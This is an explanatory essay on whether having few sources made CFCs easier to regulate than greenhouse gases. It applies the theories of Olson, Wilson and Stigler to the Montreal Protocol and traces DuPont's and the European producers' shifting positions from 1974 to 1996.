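# Few CFC producers, billions of greenhouse gas emitters: how the number of sources affects regulation

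## How the number of sources is thought to affect regulation

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases made of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. For much of the twentieth century, manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans, foams and solvents because they do not burn, are not very toxic and hardly react with anything. Because they are so stable, CFCs drift intact into the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins about 10 to 15 kilometres up, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before it forms a harmless compound. Stratospheric ozone absorbs most of the sun's more damaging ultraviolet radiation, so a thinner ozone layer causes more skin cancer and cataracts and harms crops and marine life.

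Greenhouse gases let sunlight through but absorb, lower in the atmosphere, part of the heat that the Earth's surface gives off, which warms the climate. Carbon dioxide, mostly from burning coal, oil and gas, causes the largest share of the warming. Methane comes from cattle, rice fields, landfills and leaking gas equipment, and nitrous oxide comes mainly from fertilized soil. Ozone depletion and climate change overlap somewhat, because CFCs also trap heat.

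Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting substances, in 1987. It originally required industrial countries to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments required a full phase-out by 1996 in developed countries and 2010 in developing ones, and set up a fund to help developing countries pay for it. Every member state of the United Nations has ratified the treaty, and CFC production for ordinary uses has almost ceased. In 1992, governments signed a framework convention on climate change that contained no binding cuts. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set numerical targets for industrial countries, but the United States never ratified it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The world now emits far more carbon dioxide than it did in 1992.

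A common explanation for the difference is the number of sources. A small group of chemical companies made the CFCs, while nearly everyone on Earth causes some greenhouse gas emissions. If that explanation is right, it also matters for governing artificial intelligence, where a few developers train the most capable models. But the explanation is complicated, partly because "the number of sources" can mean several things, and partly because the theorists who have studied small groups of firms most closely do not expect them to be easy to regulate.

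### Counting sources

Source concentration means how few actors account for most of a harmful product or emission, and it depends on where in the supply chain one counts. Chemical plants were at the top of the CFC chain. Below them were the companies that filled spray cans, blew foam and built refrigerators, and at the bottom was every household that owned a refrigerator. Fossil carbon has a similar chain, running from mines and wells through refineries and power stations to cars and boilers. The familiar contrast between a few CFC makers and billions of greenhouse gas emitters therefore compares the top of one chain with the bottom of the other. A fair comparison has to count both at the same layer, but some emissions, such as methane from cattle, have no upper layer to count because nobody manufactures them.

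Lawmakers choose where in the supply chain a rule applies, which is called the point of regulation. They can limit the tonnes a factory makes or the cans a shopper buys, and the choice determines how many parties the regulator has to deal with.

Economists have two standard measures of concentration. The top-four share is the combined market share of the four largest firms. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of every firm's squared percentage share, which gives large firms extra weight. It runs from near zero up to 10,000 for a monopoly. In an invented market of five firms with shares of 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8 percent, the top four hold 92 percent, and the index is 1,600 + 625 + 225 + 144 + 64 = 2,658. In a market of a thousand equal firms, each has 0.1 percent, so the top four hold 0.4 percent and the index is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10.

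| Invented market | Top-four share | Herfindahl-Hirschman index |
|---|---|---|
| Five firms (40, 25, 15, 12 and 8 percent) | 92 percent | 2,658 |
| A thousand equal firms | 0.4 percent | 10 |
| A thousand firms, one with half the market and the rest equal | about 50 percent | about 2,500 |

The last row shows why a count alone can mislead. That market has a thousand firms, yet by the index it is almost as concentrated as the market of five. A regulator who controls the largest firm has dealt with half the problem. The other half lies with 999 small firms, and neither the count nor the index shows how hard they will be to reach.

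### Olson on small and large groups

The standard argument about group size comes from *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) by the economist Mancur Olson. Olson argued that even when all members of a group want a result, they do not all want to pay for it. Earlier social scientists had mostly assumed that people with a common interest would act on it. If lobbyists defeat a tax on an industry, every firm escapes the tax, including those that contributed nothing, so each firm would rather the others paid for the lobbying. Economists call such a result a collective good because the group cannot withhold it from members who did not help.

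Olson then asked when a member would pay anyway. Let V be the value of the good to the whole group, C its cost, and F the fraction of the value that goes to one member. That member gains from paying the whole cost if F × V is greater than C, that is, if F is greater than C/V.

Suppose, for example, that a proposed rule would cost the five-firm industry $100 million, divided according to market share, and that a $15 million campaign would stop it. C/V is 0.15, so any firm with more than 15 percent of the market has reason to pay for the whole campaign. The largest firm would save $40 million and come out $25 million ahead. In the industry of a thousand equal firms, the same rule would cost each firm $100,000, so none would pay for the $15 million campaign alone. At least 150 firms would have to share the cost to break even, and each of them would be better off if 150 others paid instead.

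Even the small group will spend less on lobbying than would be best for its members as a whole. The firm with 40 percent of the market stops when one more dollar of lobbying saves the industry $2.50, because its own share of that saving is only $1. The five firms together would gain from more lobbying until another dollar saved the industry only $1. The smaller firms won't make up the shortfall, because they already benefit from more lobbying than they would have paid for themselves. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. He thought it might also explain why large countries carry a disproportionate share of the cost of the United Nations and NATO.

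Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would pay the full cost. An "intermediate" group has no such member but is small enough for the others to notice when someone stops contributing. It may or may not act, and Olson could find no general solution. In large groups, which he called "latent", no single contribution makes a noticeable difference, and members will act together only if they are compelled to or get something that non-members do not, as when doctors join a medical association for its journals and its help with malpractice suits. Consumers, taxpayers and people who breathe polluted air are latent groups, but the firms in a typical industry are not. Olson took this to be the main reason business is so much better organized than anyone else. He cited a count of 421 American trade associations in metal products, 153 of which had fewer than 20 members. The count fits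 his theory, though it does not measure how often the associations get what they want.

Olson also limited the argument in a way that matters for climate policy. An industry is strong on questions specific to it, such as a tariff or a tax loophole. But business as a whole is a large, latent group like any other, and Olson thought it had no special advantage over labor or the professions on questions that divide the whole country.

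Other scholars have disputed the link between size and success. In a formal model of rival groups competing for a prize, Esteban and Ray, in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, found that the larger group can be more effective. The result depends on how fast the burden of effort rises. If doubling a member's effort at least quadruples the burden, larger groups do better whatever the prize. For example, if the burden is the square of effort, one member who supplies 100 units bears a burden of 10,000, while a hundred members who supply one unit each bear a total of 100. This seems to fit letters, marches and evenings spent in meetings. It fits money less well, since giving a second million dollars burdens a firm about as much as giving the first, and Olson's argument is probably strongest where lobbying is mostly a matter of money.

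The history of environmental law also fits Olson's model poorly. R. Shep Melnick, in *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* (1998), pointed out that national environmental groups should barely exist by Olson's logic, yet in the United States they had lasted for decades and forced companies to spend enormous sums on pollution control. Some offered members calendars and discounts, as Olson would predict, and some lived on foundation grants or legal fees won in court. Melnick gave more weight to conviction, arguing that people send small sums and staff work long hours for little pay because they believe in the cause. He called Olson's model "not so much wrong as seriously incomplete", which seems about right, since it explains why small groups have an advantage but does not show that large ones always lose.

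### Wilson's four kinds of regulatory politics

Olson's theory is about who organizes. The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), a book he edited, that the kind of politics a rule produces depends on who bears its burden and who gains from it. *Models of Regulation*, James V. DeLong's 1982 review of the book, sets out the four combinations. The examples in the table come from Stanford University's teaching aid *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*.

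| Costs fall on | Benefits go to | Wilson's name for it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | Increases in welfare |
| A few | A few | Interest group politics | Telecommunications |
| Many | A few | Client politics | Rivers and harbors projects |
| A few | Many | Entrepreneurial politics | Closing tax loopholes |

Client politics favors an industry because the people who bear the burden have too little at stake to object. In entrepreneurial politics, a few bear the burden and many benefit. The few have strong reason to fight and, by Olson's argument, the means to do it, while the many hardly notice what they would gain. On this view, a rule of this kind passes only when someone, whom Wilson calls the "entrepreneur", rouses the public. Melnick's example is the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who labelled votes in Congress as for or against the consumer and relied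 on reporters and rival candidates to publicize them, without organizing consumers himself. After he had roused the public a few times, the threat of doing so again was often enough.

CFC control looks like a clear case of entrepreneurial politics. A few producers stood to lose a product line, while the benefits, including a lower risk of skin cancer, would be spread thinly across everyone alive and people not yet born. Under Wilson's scheme, this is where the chemical companies should resist hardest. Greenhouse gases are harder to classify. A limit on coal mining would hit a few companies hard, so it belongs with CFCs, but a petrol tax falls on every driver, which makes it majoritarian politics. Much the same reduction in emissions can therefore fall into different categories depending on the point of regulation. These categories are also rough, because companies pass some of their costs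 on to customers, and millions of people may end up paying for a law that applies to only a few firms.

DeLong relayed another objection, from the legal scholar Peter Schuck, that often nobody knows in advance who will bear the costs and who will benefit. This seriously limits the scheme's use for prediction. A chemical company facing a ban on one product may also be best placed to sell the replacement. It cannot tell whether the ban will hurt it until it knows what the replacement will cost and who else can make it.

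### Stigler and industry capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. In Wilson's entrepreneurial politics, by contrast, industry fights regulation. Later writers call Stigler's idea regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese noted in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he did not use that phrase in the article.

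Stigler reasoned that an industry can use the state's power to compel, which no firm has. It might use that power to get cash, but new firms would soon arrive to claim part of the subsidy, so it usually does better to ask for limits on entry. It may also ask for curbs on rival products or for official control of prices. In return, it provides the votes and money that politicians need. The losers, usually consumers, each lose too little to make it worth finding out what has happened. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American airline regulator, which had not admitted any new trunk airlines since it was created in 1938.

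His statistical evidence is mixed. He found decent evidence that organized interests shape rules in the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railroads. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where roads were better, and where railroads carried goods over longer distances and so had less to fear from trucks. These factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. He had much less evidence on concentration itself. He offered it only as a plausible conjecture that a more concentrated industry can put more resources into a campaign for legislation. His closest test was a study of when states began to license eleven occupations. Occupations whose members lived close together in large cities tended to be licensed earlier,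 but the statistics explained at best a third of the variation and sometimes almost none. Living close together is also different from being in a market with few firms.

One of Stigler's tables suggests that small firms also have some political influence. When the federal government allocated rights to import cheap foreign oil in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed, while the largest received 3.8 percent. The small refineries thus got more of the quotas than their market share would have given them.

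Wilson thought capture theory was much too simple. He wrote that a single explanation of regulatory politics is "about as helpful as a single explanation of politics generally ...". Melnick made a related criticism about environmental rules, arguing that companies sometimes profit from a rule but that this does not show they brought it about. He found companies to be the junior partners in what the economist Bruce Yandle called alliances of "Baptists and bootleggers", after the two groups that favor a ban on Sunday liquor sales, the Baptists on principle and the bootleggers for the extra business. Melnick counted ozone protection among these alliances.

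Still, Stigler's argument implies that a limit on CFC production could benefit the producers, because restricting supply can raise the price. In an example from Olson's book, buyers have no ready substitute, so a 1 percent cut in output raises the price by 4 percent and the industry takes in about 3 percent more. Firms rarely manage this by themselves, because any firm that stays out of the agreement can expand and take the others' customers. Olson noted that such schemes tend to need every firm in the market, whereas a lobbying campaign can succeed without some of them. A government can force every firm to take part. A handful of producers might therefore fight a cap on their product, as Wilson's scheme implies, or come to welcome one that keeps newcomers out and gives them the quotas. Olson's theory suggests that they will be effective in either case, but it does not predict which side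 they will take.

### Easier to watch, better able to resist

Having few sources is thought to help regulators mostly for practical reasons. An agency that can carry out 50 inspections a year could visit each firm in the five-firm market ten times a year, but each firm in the thousand-firm market only once in twenty years. Cheating is also easier to detect. If the firm with 8 percent of the market secretly doubles its output, total output rises by 8 percent, and somebody will probably notice. If a firm with 0.1 percent does the same, the increase is too small to distinguish from measurement error. Bargaining is easier as well, because five firms can negotiate directly, while a thousand need representatives, who then have to persuade the firms they represent.

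Having few sources helps the firms as much as it helps the regulator. The firms can also meet easily, and they can see which of them has failed to pay for lobbying. They usually know more than the regulator about what a substitute would cost, and a small group can more easily agree on what to say about it. Punishing a firm can also be harder when there are few. An agency can close one firm in a thousand without customers noticing, but closing a firm that makes 40 percent of a product may leave hospitals or food warehouses without it.

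Theory alone cannot tell which effect is larger, so the cases have to, and four questions put to each of them make a comparison possible:

1. How many sources were there at each layer of the supply chain, and how unequal were they in size? A count at a single layer can make almost any problem look concentrated or scattered.
2. Who could measure what the sources made or emitted? The answer may be a government inspector, a customs officer, the firms' own accountants or a scientist sampling the air.
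3. Who had to agree before a rule could take effect? This covers firms and states, which can give very different numbers, since companies from a few countries may supply a hundred others.
4. Who could be punished for breaking the rule, and by whom? A fine needs a court with power over the offender, and between states the nearest equivalent is usually a restriction on trade.

The number of sources is never the only difference between two cases. A product with a cheap substitute is easier to ban than one without, however many firms make it, and voters are quicker to back a rule against a danger they already fear. When a product has both few sources and a cheap substitute, quick success in regulating it is weak evidence for either explanation. Cases with only one of the two are more informative, such as a concentrated industry that held off regulation for decades or a scattered one that governments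 managed to control.

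## The chemical firms that made CFCs, 1974 to 1996

### How many producers there were

The fullest list of CFC producers comes from the producers themselves. Through an American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, they paid for joint research on the ozone question and published their combined output every year. The association's *1980 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1981) lists 20 companies, one of which, Union Carbide, had left the business in 1977. (FC-11 and FC-12, now known as CFC-11 and CFC-12, are the two most common CFCs.) Of the 19 still active, five were in the United States, four in Japan, two each in Britain, France and West Germany, and one each in Australia, Canada, Italy and the Netherlands. The Canadian company was a branch of the American firm DuPont that reported separately, so the number of independent producers was slightly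 lower.

Four more companies, two in India and two in Argentina, stayed outside the group. The Argentine companies stopped production in 1979. State enterprises in the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and China also made CFCs. Together with the 19, these make about two dozen producers, though nobody in the West knew how many plants the communist countries had.

Other published counts cover different groups of companies. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) gives 13 producers in 1988 and 17 by the mid-1990s, but these were the members of a joint program to test substitutes. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997) refers to fewer than half a dozen "major" producers, meaning only the largest. *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances* (McDonald 1989) lists seven American makers of CFCs and halons, which are related chemicals used in fire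 extinguishers. Five are the American CFC makers on the association's list, and the other two presumably made only halons.

DuPont was the largest producer by a wide margin. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that it had more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of world capacity in the mid-1970s. RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News' *DuPont Now Favors Controls on Chemicals Harming Earth's Ozone* (1986) puts its share of world output at 20 to 25 percent. Output figures are roughly consistent with these estimates. In 1986 the reporting companies made 749,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12, with 372,000 from the European Economic Community, 238,000 from the United States and 139,000 from elsewhere. Half of the American output would be 16 percent of the total, and DuPont's plants in Canada, the Netherlands and Latin America could account for the rest of its share.

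Better figures exist for the American market, because the government later rationed CFCs according to each company's business in 1986. The Code of Federal Regulations lists the starting amounts for CFC-11. The shares below are of the seven companies' combined amount.

| Company | CFC-11 allowance (tonnes) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| DuPont | 32,054 | 35 percent |
| Allied-Signal | 22,684 | 25 percent |
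| Elf Atochem | 21,740 | 24 percent |
| LaRoche | 12,696 | 14 percent |
| ICI, Hoechst and Kali-Chemie (American branches) | 1,941 | 2 percent |

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for this market is about 2,600, almost the same as for the invented market of five firms. The amounts cover a single chemical and include imports but not exports, so DuPont's share may differ from its share of all American production. When McDonald wrote in 1989, the French company Atochem had already acquired Racon, the smallest American producer, and Atochem's parent, Elf Aquitaine, had made an offer for Pennwalt, the third largest.

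All of these figures omit some CFCs. Ferguson, Muir and Young (1990), in *Technology Trends in CFC and Halons Replacement*, estimated that the world used 1.14 million tons of CFCs in 1986. The reporting companies' 749,000 tonnes are about two-thirds of that. The rest was other CFCs, such as the cleaning solvent CFC-113, and production by firms outside the group.

### How the firms reported their output

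Scientists who wanted to predict ozone loss needed to know how much CFC the world was making, but a company would not want its rivals to see its sales. Each producer therefore sent a questionnaire directly to the accounting firm Alexander Grant & Company in Washington, giving its production, its sales by type of use, and its own estimate of the likely error. The firm added up the answers and published only the totals. This method keeps each company's figures private when 19 companies report, but if only two did, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's.

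Ozone loss depends on how much CFC escapes rather than how much factories make. A spray can releases its CFC almost at once, a refrigerator holds it until it leaks or is scrapped, and rigid insulating foam can hold it for decades. DuPont's scientists therefore applied a separate release rate to each use. For 1980, they calculated that the companies had made 289,600 tonnes of CFC-11 and that 247,500 tonnes had escaped, some of it from products made years earlier. The difference, about 42,000 tonnes, was added to the "bank", the CFC already made but still held in equipment, foam or storage. The bank then stood at 648,000 tonnes, more than two years' production.

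The system's weakness was that nobody audited the companies' figures. The accountants stated in their covering letter that they had not tried to verify them. The companies estimated their errors at little more than 1 percent of all the CFC-11 and CFC-12 they had ever made, but that estimate allows only for honest mistakes, not for deliberate misreporting.

The figures for producers outside the group were close to guesswork. The Chemical Manufacturers Association's *1981 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1982) took published Soviet output for 1968 to 1975, which had grown by 18 percent a year, and assumed that it had kept growing at that rate. It put Eastern Europe's output at 15 percent of the Soviet figure and China's at zero. On these assumptions, outsiders made about 16 percent of the world's CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1981. The previous year's estimate was an average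 of the member companies' guesses. The change of method cut the estimate of total CFC-11 production in the communist countries through 1980 by nearly half and raised the estimate for CFC-12 by nearly half.

Atmospheric measurements provided a partial check on the companies' figures. By the early 1980s, the Atmospheric Lifetime Experiment was tracking the amount of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in the atmosphere, and the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *World Production and Release of Chlorofluorocarbons 11 and 12 Through 1981* (1982) linked the need for good release estimates to the experiment's lengthening record. If the atmosphere gained more CFCs than the companies' figures implied, someone might be underreporting, or CFCs might last longer in the atmosphere than scientists thought. The experiment needed those same figures to estimate how long CFCs lasted. It could reveal a large discrepancy,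 but it could not identify the company responsible.

Governments depended on the same companies for information. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1985)644* (1985) relied on production and sales figures that the European producers had supplied. Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator at Montreal, told the US Senate that the Community based its position largely on "self-serving data" and arguments from a few companies, chiefly ICI of Britain, Atochem of France and Hoechst of Germany. He had negotiated against the Community, so his wording is not neutral, but the Commission's memorandum supports his account of where the data came from.

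The Montreal Protocol regulates CFCs where they are made and where they cross borders, because the users who release most of them are too widely dispersed to monitor. Less than 2 percent escapes during manufacture, McDonald explained. Each government reports its production, imports and exports to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 10 and exports 30 has consumed 80, even if some of it is still in a warehouse. Negotiators also gave each chemical an ozone depletion potential, which compares the damage it does with that of the same weight of CFC-11. CFC-12 has a potential of 1.0 and CFC-115 has one of 0.6, so 100 tonnes of each together count as 160 tonnes toward the limit.

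This makes the arithmetic simple, but a country's total still depends on what its few producers and importers tell the government. UNEP also kept the national figures confidential, which made outside checks harder. In a country with one producer, the national production figure would have revealed that company's output. Reporting was also incomplete at first. When UNEP compared consumption in 1986 and 1989, it could include only the countries that had sent full data for both years.

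### Resistance, 1974 to 1985

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, published the theory that CFCs destroy stratospheric ozone. DuPont and other producers responded by putting $3 million to $5 million into university studies through their trade association, and DuPont lobbied Congress to wait two or three years for the results. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. It also warned that industries tied to CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people.

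Accounts of DuPont's attitude in these years differ. Greenpeace's hostile case study *Du Pont* cites a trade magazine of July 1975 in which the company's chairman called the ozone depletion theory "a science fiction tale". Maxwell and Briscoe describe Irving Shapiro, then chairman, as a lawyer who thought it futile to fight every environmental law and sent a senior executive to help draft the Toxic Substances Control Act. Both accounts could be true, since Maxwell and Briscoe also say that DuPont backed broad environmental laws while resisting rules on its own products.

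DuPont's customers began to abandon CFCs before DuPont did. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans, and other brands followed. This put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. In 1978 the federal government banned nearly all aerosol uses of CFCs. The reporting companies' combined output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 fell from a peak of 812,522 tonnes in 1974 to below 600,000 tonnes by 1982.

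The aerosol ban hurt American producers for years. They had too many plants for the remaining demand, and CFC prices, after inflation, stayed flat for more than a decade. European governments had refused to impose a similar ban, so ICI and Atochem went on selling CFCs for spray cans. Maxwell and Briscoe cite an estimate that American firms lost 20 percent of the world market because the United States acted alone.

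In 1980, after the National Academy of Sciences had predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16 percent of the ozone layer, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to regulate other uses too. DuPont helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby group of producers and companies that used CFCs in their products. The group had little to do because the public had lost interest once CFCs were out of spray cans, the Reagan administration was unsympathetic to new rules, and by 1983 the Academy had lowered its forecast to between 2 and 4 percent. DuPont dropped its research on substitutes, on which Falkner reports it had spent some $70 million in the late 1970s. Its scientists had found several candidates, but all were either too toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs while CFCs were still on sale.

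### DuPont's decisions of 1986 and 1988

By 1986 the company's position was less comfortable. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, had sued EPA for failing to act on its own finding that CFCs were dangerous. According to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*, the settlement committed the agency to a decision on domestic production. In 1985 British scientists had reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which none of the models had predicted. CFC sales were also growing again, as refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam made up for the lost aerosol sales.

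That June two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, found that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tried. They concluded that production should rise no further, and senior managers agreed. Meanwhile, EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate cut of 85 percent would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. Steed and the Alliance's director, Kevin Fay, believed that strict American rules were coming unless the industry acted first.

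DuPont let the Alliance announce its change of policy in September 1986 before announcing its own. In its position statement, DuPont backed an international protocol to cap worldwide emissions rather than a ban, arguing that the problem was global and that controls raised trade issues. It wanted 20 to 30 years to replace CFCs, while EPA wanted 10, and it still maintained that the science did not justify immediate cuts. When governments agreed at Montreal in September 1987 to halve production by the end of the century, DuPont accepted the treaty as better than the stricter domestic rules it feared.

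In the last days of the talks, the American government tried to protect its producers further. It wanted the treaty to take effect only when countries with about 90 percent of world production had approved it. The Los Angeles Times (1987) pointed out that this would have given every producing country a veto. The demand failed, and the final text required approval by 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption.

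DuPont changed its policy again six months later. On March 15, 1988, an international group of scientists, the Ozone Trends Panel, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already thinned by 1.7 to 3 percent over the year and by up to 6 percent in winter. McFarland had been the panel's only member from industry. Nine days after the report, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. According to the chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*, it had refused to do so three weeks before. The promise depended on substitutes becoming available, and DuPont gave its customers little warning. Some of them had been its political allies for more than a decade and owned billions of dollars' worth of equipment that ran on CFCs.

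### How ICI, Atochem and Hoechst differed

In 1986, European producers suspected that DuPont had made a breakthrough in CFC substitutes and wanted a treaty to give itself a head start. Their trade committee accepted the idea of a limit on world production, but only one high enough to let output keep growing. Atochem opposed the treaty until the negotiations ended.

The European producers also had more to lose then. Aerosols still took over half of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 sold in the Community, and European plants exported another 110,000 tonnes a year. But the large share going to aerosols made the treaty's first cuts easy for Europe once it had signed, because spray-can makers could switch to cheap propellants that the Americans had used for a decade. DuPont's remaining customers were mostly in refrigeration, air conditioning, foam and electronics, where CFCs were harder to replace.

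After the Montreal Protocol, the European firms chose different substitutes for CFCs. ICI invested mainly in hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't harm the ozone layer but do warm the climate. Atochem, like DuPont, developed HFCs but also expanded production of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which damage ozone less than CFCs do. The governments' positions followed their firms' choices. In the early 1980s the United States had been the main advocate of strict controls, but Falkner shows that by the early 1990s European countries other than France were pressing for an early end to HCFCs and the Americans were reluctant. France had a direct stake because the state owned 58 percent of Atochem's parent company.

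Hoechst had the least at stake, since CFCs brought in only 0.5 percent of its turnover of about 40 billion marks. Greenpeace was also campaigning against the company. Hoechst endorsed an eventual phase-out in December 1988, after a parliamentary commission had called for a 95 percent cut. In April 1989 it set itself a deadline of 1995, and Solvay, the only other producer in Germany, did the same. The German government then argued for a 1995 deadline for the whole European Community. Britain, France and Spain wanted 2000, which the Community adopted for its own ban. Hoechst stopped making CFCs in 1994 and, by Falkner's account, was the first chemical company to do so.

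The same close ties between a few firms and their governments therefore delayed European controls until 1987 and, once Hoechst had changed its position, helped to speed them up.

### Allowances and the excise tax

The treaty has no power over companies, so each government had to control its own. The American system was the simplest to run. In August 1988 EPA gave each of the five American CFC producers, along with a few importers, a yearly allowance proportional to its 1986 business. To make or import more, a company had to obtain part of another company's allowance.

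Congress tightened the schedule in 1990, and EPA (1992) set out how the allowances would shrink. A company that transferred 1,000 tonnes of allowances to another lost 1,010 tonnes of its own, so every trade slightly reduced the national total. Producers could exceed their allowances to supply developing countries if they could show where the CFCs were going. They also had to keep daily records of output and report to the agency. EPA could administer the rule with a small staff because it applied to a handful of companies. To control CFCs where they were used, the agency would have had to deal with every refrigerator factory, foam plant and garage that serviced car air conditioners.

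The treaty also let one government transfer part of its production quota to another for "industrial rationalization", so that a multinational firm could close its least economical plants and concentrate production in the others. It put pressure on countries that stayed out mainly by restricting trade. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993.

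Allowances also created a problem by making CFCs scarce, which could raise producers' profits. Suppose a kilogram costs $1 to make, and the limit on supply pushes the price up to $3. The producer gains $2 a kilogram by selling less, much as Stigler would have predicted. If the government then taxes each kilogram at $1.50, buyers still pay $3 because the supply is unchanged, but the producer keeps only 50 cents of the gain. The actual tax worked this way, though it could also raise prices if it exceeded the gain from scarcity. Maxwell and Briscoe describe it as a windfall profits tax that environmental groups had asked for. They place it in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, but Congress had enacted it in a 1989 budget law.

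By this time DuPont wanted a faster phase-out. Governments had agreed in London in 1990 to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000. In 1991 DuPont executives took new findings about Arctic ozone to the head of EPA and urged him to bring the American deadline forward, and President George H. W. Bush later moved it to the end of 1995. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993), the rule that put the faster schedule into effect, responded to petitions from industry as well as environmental groups. Most CFC production in rich countries ended at the start of 1996. The main exceptions were for a few essential uses and for export to developing countries, where other producers were expanding.

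### Why the producers accepted controls

Historians of the treaty broadly agree on what the companies did but disagree about why. The main explanations are that the producers expected to profit from substitutes, that the scientific evidence persuaded them, that American firms feared rules that would bind only them, and that competition between firms broke up their resistance. Each explanation fits some of the facts, but they don't all fit the same ones.

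Maxwell and Briscoe argue that profit gave DuPont a reason to support restrictions on CFCs. CFCs had become a cheap bulk product with thin margins, and DuPont had to give large customers heavy discounts. The company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. They were also harder to make and required investments of hundreds of millions of dollars, which would keep small competitors out. Customers would accept the higher price because the CFC was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator or an air conditioner. But they would not switch voluntarily, so the new market depended on governments to restrict CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that public alarm and scientific knowledge were necessary as well as profit.

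The advances that proved the alternatives to CFCs workable came after governments had agreed to cut CFCs by half, according to Edward Parson, who wrote the history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003). In comments quoted in the blog post *lost in ozone again* (2011), he rejected as "simply wrong" a popular, stronger version of this argument, that the treaty was easy because a substitute was ready. The dates support his account. DuPont revived its research only in 1986 and spent the most after the treaty, over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. In 1988 nobody expected commercial quantities of HFC-134a, the main replacement in refrigeration, before 1993. Maxwell and Briscoe are right that chemists had identified promising compounds by the early 1980s, but companies still had to establish that the compounds were safe and that factories could make them at an affordable price.

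A more serious problem with profit as an explanation for the timing is that DuPont already had a reason to favor expensive substitutes in 1980. CFC margins had been poor since the late 1970s, and the company had its list of candidates. Yet it organized a lobby against EPA's 1980 proposal and dropped the research. The European companies had much the same long-term interest in substitutes, as Maxwell and Briscoe themselves say, but they resisted for longer. Something other than profit must account for the change in 1986 and for the difference between the American and European companies.

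Fear of American rules fits both. By 1986 NRDC's settlement was forcing EPA to decide, and DuPont's own staff thought strict regulation was inevitable. American producers had already lost business abroad because of an aerosol ban that their rivals escaped, while ICI and Atochem had no such experience and faced no comparable lawsuit. Fear of American rules also explains why DuPont asked for an international limit and not a domestic one. Its support depended on assurances from American officials that the treaty would give European producers no advantage. For 1986, this seems the best supported of the four explanations.

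That explanation works less well for DuPont's decision in March 1988. The treaty was in place by then, its first cuts were years away, and EPA was preparing domestic rules that matched it. The science, however, had changed. DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, said that the company acted as soon as it had hard evidence, and another official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. A company could easily say such things whatever its motives. Maxwell and Briscoe discount these statements and argue that the decision had in effect been clear since 1986. But DuPont's refusal three weeks earlier is hard to reconcile with that argument, and suggests that the panel's report affected at least the timing of the decision.

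The evidence alone cannot explain DuPont's decision. Falkner notes that the report did not prove the case against CFCs or call for any particular policy, and that most industries using CFCs read the same findings and kept defending the treaty as it stood. DuPont had fought controls in 1980, when the official forecast was of much larger ozone losses. By 1988 it was two years into a new research program, which made the evidence easier to accept. Its officials also expected the findings to bring faster regulation whatever the company did.

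Rivalry between firms helps to explain why the industry moved so quickly after that. DuPont's head of external affairs argued for an immediate announcement partly because he thought another producer would otherwise make one first and get the credit. Falkner stresses the split among producers that followed. While they all said a phase-out was impossible, governments had little basis for disagreeing because they had no substitutes program of their own. Once DuPont, the largest producer, said it could be done, the others could no longer argue that it was impossible. ICI responded that the end of CFCs had been clear for some time.

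This effect depended on the small number of producers, and especially on DuPont's size. DuPont had a fifth of the world market, so its announcement changed what customers expected to be able to buy, and it had enough money for research to make its promise credible. An announcement by a smaller producer such as Racon would probably have changed very little. But rivalry does not explain why DuPont went first, and the same small group of producers had maintained a united front for 12 years.

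The substitutes also turned out to be less profitable than DuPont had hoped. The excise tax took part of the gain from scarcity. In 1990 Congress limited HCFCs, which DuPont had planned to use to meet up to 40 percent of future demand. Electronics manufacturers, who had been its most profitable remaining CFC customers, found ways to clean circuit boards without buying a replacement. DuPont may still have expected to profit, since companies often misjudge new markets, so the money the producers eventually made is poor evidence of what motivated them in 1986.

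## CFC users and the CFCs left in equipment

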